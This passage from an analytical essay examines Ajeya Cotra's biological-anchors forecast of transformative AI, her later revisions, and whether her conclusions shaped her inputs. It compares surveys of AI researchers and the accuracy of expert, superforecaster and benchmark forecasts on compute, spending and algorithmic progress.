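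Transformative AI, by Cotra's definition, has not arrived as of October 2026. Alexander and the LessWrong writer both treat the draft's date as a failure because informed people now expect an earlier one. Those people may be right, and the trend Cotra assumed for algorithms was measurably wrong. But the verdict on the date is provisional, since Alexander and the LessWrong writer are judging one forecast by newer ones.

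### Cotra's revisions

According to Cotra's two-year update, in 2020 she put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. By August 2022 she had raised this to about 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She described most of the reasons for these changes as "updates made from thinking about things more and talking about them with people."

Some of the reasons came from evidence about new models. Deep learning had kept improving as developers scaled it up, without a major failure, and had progressed faster than she expected in some areas.

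Other reasons concerned how she had set up the problem. She had begun to picture a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, namely systems that speed up research, especially AI research. Her main argument for long horizons had been that a model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and she now thought it might not. She added a separate anchor for a much larger GPT-style model and gave more weight to the kind of feedback that Davidson later modelled.

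The second group of changes could shift the date a great deal without any new measurements. In the table of anchors, switching from a medium to a short horizon moves the date nine years earlier, which is nearly the whole of her revision. Some of these changes drew on technical judgement, particularly the one about learning efficiency, but she could have made most of the changes in 2020.

Cotra continued to revise her dates. In a November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ege Erdil, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said four years and Erdil said forty. These dates aren't directly comparable with forecasts of transformative AI, which is a different milestone. Alexander supposed in 2026 that Cotra's timelines had shortened further.

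### Whether the date came first

A commenter on Alexander's retrospective suggested that Cotra's conclusion might have shaped her inputs. He thought that if she had got the rate of algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. He suspected her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit. His evidence was that her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, although by her own account most of the revision wasn't caused by events in the world. He acknowledged that she made it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed public opinion far more.

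Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom in choosing the rate. She had relied on the only suitable study and was open about adjusting its figure. Using that figure unchanged would still have given a date that was too late. By the rough calculation used earlier for the corrected growth rates, it would have made the date only about four years earlier.

The commenter replied that the 2022 revision showed how many other inputs Cotra could have changed. The weights are the best example. Cotra told Kokotajlo that she had removed low compute requirements with an explicit formula, but had handled high ones by giving their anchors less weight, according to the "holistic balance of evidence." A forecaster's sense of what date is plausible can easily influence weights set this way without the forecaster noticing.

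Her other choices don't fit so well with the suggestion that she was cautiously protecting a respectable date. She projected far more spending on training runs than superforecasters did two years later, and that bold projection made her date earlier.

Open Philanthropy could also have exerted pressure. A commenter on the LessWrong reply argued that any bureaucracy can commission a long report with equations and somehow choose a sincere person whose conclusion won't shock it. Yudkowsky similarly charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that a belief in thirty-year timelines had controlled the foundation's grants. People who had dealt with the foundation answered that it had mostly funded work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AI, where it could make more difference. One of them recalled that its staff refused to tell him their views, in case the researchers they funded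 adopted them. Another remembered that at a private talk in 2018, advisers close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. These personal recollections suggest pressure on what people said in public more than on what Cotra entered in her model.

Yudkowsky also asked Kokotajlo why, if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally easily, he should not admit that the intuition comes first and the inputs follow. Kokotajlo said that, as far as he could remember, the model had changed his intuitions. He agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe, and said he uses models partly to express and refine his own intuitions. The commenter who first raised the suspicion about Cotra conceded that it is worryingly hard to disprove.

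## What researchers believe and how well they forecast

The suspicion that Cotra chose her inputs to produce a comfortable date would matter less if researchers broadly agreed on better ones. Individual critics such as Lin, Hobbhahn and Dettmers can't show whether such agreement exists. Several groups have surveyed hundreds or thousands of researchers about what drives progress in AI, and others have compared the accuracy of experts' and generalists' predictions.

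### What limits a researcher's own work

In the summer of 2022 CSET, the Georgetown group that had just predicted a break in the growth of compute, asked AI researchers in the United States what held back their projects. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, which started from a list of 27,172 people who had published in leading AI venues and 3,894 who worked on AI in industry. Only 533 of them answered, and 410 finished the questionnaire, two thirds of them from universities and 29% from industry.

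Talent ranked first on almost every measure. Of the researchers surveyed, 90% said talent was very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If the budget of their current project doubled, 52% said they would hire people first and about a fifth would buy compute first. Researchers rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% said they had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they didn't have enough compute.

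Gelles and colleagues also asked what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The figures for compute were 59% and 40% respectively, but these are not the shares of researchers who consider it the main driver.

| Factor | Strongly agree it drove the past decade | Strongly agree it will drive the next |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
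| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents rated each factor separately and didn't have to pick a main driver, so one person could strongly agree about all five, and the first column adds up to 202%. A researcher who moved from strong to ordinary agreement also counts towards the fall from 59% to 40%. But compute still drops from first place to fourth, and the change is too large to be chance.

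Researchers who expect algorithms to matter more than they used to differ from Cotra in emphasis but don't contradict her. Her formula has a separate term for algorithms, and their view implies that it should be higher. Her value for that term did turn out to be too low.

### Why the heaviest users answer differently

Respondents who had used the most GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on their biggest project worried most about getting enough compute in future. They were also more likely to have changed their plans for lack of compute, and to believe that compute had driven progress and would continue to. Academics in this group were the most worried.

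Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers choose projects that fit the computing power they have. A researcher with eight graphics processors, for example, would pick questions that eight can answer, and then truthfully report that compute doesn't limit their work. One respondent described doing this on purpose and thought there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" that didn't need more compute.

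Hardly anyone in the sample worked at the scale that Cotra's forecast is about. The top bracket began at 500,000 GPU-hours, and so few people fell into it that Gelles and colleagues merged it with the bracket below. The largest training run of 2025, at about 4e26 FLOP, would take 280 million to 560 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 at the speeds such runs usually reach, which is more than 500 times that threshold. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute constrains progress towards more general models, and describe this as the concern of a small minority of researchers.

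Documents about that minority's work do list compute among the main causes of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress at the frontier. It reports that each year the compute used in the largest runs grows about fivefold, algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold, and datasets grow 2.5-fold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names the same three drivers and cites developers' spending as evidence that they believe this. Developers could be wrong, and they have an interest in believing it, but they have far more experience with large runs than the typical respondent to CSET's survey.

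The survey shows that compute is a secondary concern in most AI researchers' work, but Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on what limits most AI research. The survey therefore can't be used to determine whether she neglected a view that practitioners share.

### The 76% who doubt scaling

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, bears more directly on the forecast. AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey drew 475 respondents, about 67% of them in universities and 19% in companies. AAAI (2025) published it in a report on the future of the field, which a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote between summer 2024 and spring 2025.

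Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about, so the 76% may not be a share of all 475. The theme on AI with physical bodies drew 31% of respondents, and *AI Perception vs. Reality* drew 36%. If about a third chose general intelligence, the 76% is about 120 people who had picked the topic themselves.

The question also gives no date or amount of compute, both of which are central to Cotra's forecast, and "current AI approaches" could mean the exact methods of 2024 or anything built on neural networks. A researcher who expects those methods to improve severalfold every year could answer "unlikely" and still expect general intelligence in the 2030s. Cotra's central requirement of 3e34 FLOP is about 75 million times the compute used in the largest training run of 2025, and few respondents can have had that much in mind.

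Some of them presumably did mean that no amount of compute would be enough. Their view is close to Lin's, but the answers don't show how many respondents hold it.

The AAAI panel itself gives a reason for caution about researchers' opinions on the future. In the chapter on ethics and safety, its members write that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much. Researchers learned to avoid speculating, and others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did it instead. They add that even five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behaviour with sentences in plain English, which developers now do routinely. If that account is right, generalists like Cotra were partly doing work that practitioners had chosen not to do, which weakens the charge of epistemic trespassing.

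### How much progress came from cheap computing

AI Impacts, a research group, regularly surveys people who publish in AI. In the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the past decade if one of five inputs had been half as large: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, or progress in algorithms.

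Halving the fall in computing costs had the largest estimated effect, and halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress had the smallest. But the differences were modest, and the paper presents this as evidence against the common view that cheaper computing is the main driver of AI progress.

Many more respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%, which the paper takes as a sign that some had misunderstood the question. Its wording is ambiguous. If computing becomes 16 times cheaper in a decade, as on Cotra's trend, half that progress could mean that it becomes 8 times cheaper, 4 times cheaper (half as many halvings of the price), or less than twice as cheap (a 47% fall in price instead of 94%). The question also lists funding separately, although companies have increased compute mostly by spending more, so part of compute's contribution is counted as funding.

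Older surveys gave different results. Gelles and colleagues cite a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, published in 2016, in which some algorithmic approaches ranked highest as contributors to human-level AI, followed by computation and then data. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found that 51.2% of the experts they surveyed thought unlimited compute would at least double the rate of progress.

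The same experts made a forecast that has since failed. Their median forecast gave more than a 75% chance that the 3.4-month doubling of compute in OpenAI's 2018 analysis would continue for ten years. That would multiply compute by about 40 billion, far more than anyone could buy at Lohn and Musser's prices. Cotra, writing about a year later, projected that spending would slow down after 2025 for this kind of reason.

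### Forecasters' numbers in Cotra's model

Numerical forecasts are easier to score than opinions about what drives progress, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced thousands of such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various catastrophic risks, who worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Three of the questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs that *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the answers into her model.

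| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 (her 2022 revision) | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

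With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 20% chance that somebody can afford to train transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% with Cotra's. The median date moves to about 2090, and even their most aggressive inputs put it at around 2065. Spending accounts for more of the difference from Cotra's results than any other input.

The superforecasters' spending forecast was also their worst miss. Spending that starts at $35 million and doubles every 8.4 years reaches only about $300 million in 2050. By the H100 calculation, the largest run of 2025 cost about $1 billion, so developers passed the superforecasters' 2050 figure about 25 years early. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was right, although she had come to doubt it in 2022 after technology shares fell.

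Rose Hadshar, who wrote the comparison with the institute, quotes the teams' reasons. Some thought training costs had been stuck near $10 million for years. Some suspected that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon spend more sensibly. One team cited the Chinchilla paper and reasoned that text was running short, so models would be smaller and use less compute, and GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. These generalists were repeating the practitioners' data objection, which was only months old. It misled them because a shortage of text at a larger scale doesn't stop a company from spending more on compute now, while there is still plenty of text to train on.

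Which price forecast was more accurate depends on how price is defined. The comparison used Epoch AI's estimates and concluded in 2023 that both forecasts were already wrong and that Cotra's revised figure would prove closer. But at rental prices and realistic speeds, the H100 gives 3e17 to 6e17 FLOP per dollar, which is near the superforecasters' number and well below Cotra's revision. The superforecasters were asked for a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Several superforecasters had also worked from an outdated Wikipedia table.

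The superforecasters predicted faster progress than Cotra only for algorithms, and their predictions there were closer to the later estimates. They had an easier question, which covered only image classifiers, and many simply extended the trend that Cotra had adjusted.

None of this tests whether machine learning experience improves forecasts, because only five or six AI specialists answered these questions. The wider group of 14 to 21 experts, which included people who study pandemics and nuclear weapons, came closer to Cotra than the superforecasters did by about a factor of ten, though the two groups' median inputs gave similar dates. On spending, the experts started much higher than the superforecasters, but the discussions persuaded them to lower their forecasts, which moved them away from the right answer.

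### Experts and generalists on AI benchmarks

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an earlier test. In August 2021 his group commissioned forecasts of the best score that any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. The group used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

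When one forecasting contest began, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On the MMLU exams they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. They had considered both results very unlikely. Progress in recognising actions in video was somewhat faster than they expected, and progress in making image classifiers resist deliberate tampering was somewhat slower. The MATH result came out on the day the forecast closed, so their error on MATH would have been much smaller with a slightly earlier deadline.

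Steinhardt argued that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse. He had thought the forecasts for MATH were too aggressive, even though he considered himself more bullish than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because models were nowhere near solving it. He admitted that he had no recorded predictions from researchers to check his claim against.

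Steinhardt changed his mind a year later. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked the public forecasting site Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He attributed the change partly to the effort experts had put into their forecasts. In 2022 he was thinking of remarks experts made in hallways, whereas the XPT asked them for probabilities and paid a little for good ones.

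The ranking is based on two benchmarks, and part of it depends on another forecast. The XPT had asked about 2024, which hadn't arrived, so Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer prediction in place of the actual result. It gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. He also found that the superforecasters' first answers on MATH had ignored Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% just as those answers were due. The experts may simply have learned of Minerva's result sooner.

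By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
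| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. This is the best evidence that knowing the field helps, but it is weak. The four questions were about the same generation of language models, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were almost equally accurate.

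The climate questions also suggest that enthusiasm for their subject may have helped the AI experts outperform the superforecasters as much as knowledge of it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the climate experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology.

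More recent one-year forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers from a survey with the results at the end of the year. The forecasts were almost exact on open-ended machine learning problems and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the forecast was 40% and the result 40.7%. The errors were no longer all in the same direction, as forecasts were too high on software repairs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low on cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% actual).

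In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a larger test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy about once a month. By comparison, only a handful of AI specialists answered the XPT's questions on compute, though the new panel, like the XPT's expert group, includes people from outside machine learning.

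### Setting the compute forecasts beside this record

Cotra's inputs compare well with other forecasters'. Her spending estimate was far more accurate than the superforecasters', even though they had two more years of evidence. Crox identified a large error in her rate of algorithmic progress, but Hobbhahn made the same error. Astral Codex Ten judges that events mostly proved her contemporaries wrong where they challenged her assumptions, even though a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

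Much of Cotra's success comes from her method of extending trends. In the scoring of the 38 questions, individual forecasters, expert or not, failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The trend Cotra got most wrong was the one she had judged would slow. Extrapolation can fail too, and experts who expected compute to keep doubling every few months were wrong. Many of the tournament's questions also concerned things that change slowly, which favours the rule.

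Newer compute forecasts use the same basic method but give earlier dates. Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology and uses more recent trends. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the model's default result as a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050, with a median of 2036. The defaults extend past trends and don't represent what Epoch AI's staff believe.

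Events have tested some inputs to these forecasts, but not the ones that mostly determine the date. The largest uncertainty in Cotra's model is how much compute transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020, and nobody in the XPT forecast that. The superforecasters evidently doubted this part of the model. With their forecasts of prices, budgets and algorithmic progress, her model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, about nine times the 3.75% they gave when asked directly. Better data on chips or spending can't close that gap.

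The superforecasters' direct answers were not very consistent, though. They gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but in the same survey they gave only 3% for the same event by 2100. The chance by the later date can't be lower. The XPT's experts were less consistent still, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", under another definition, would exist by 2060.

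Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose forecasts of transformative AI to trust. The institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about catastrophic risk this century. A benchmark score two years away depends largely on models that companies are already planning, while the arrival of transformative AI depends on things that no resolved question has covered.

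More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the AI experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the experts' 91% and the superforecasters' 99% will be too close to reveal much about either group.
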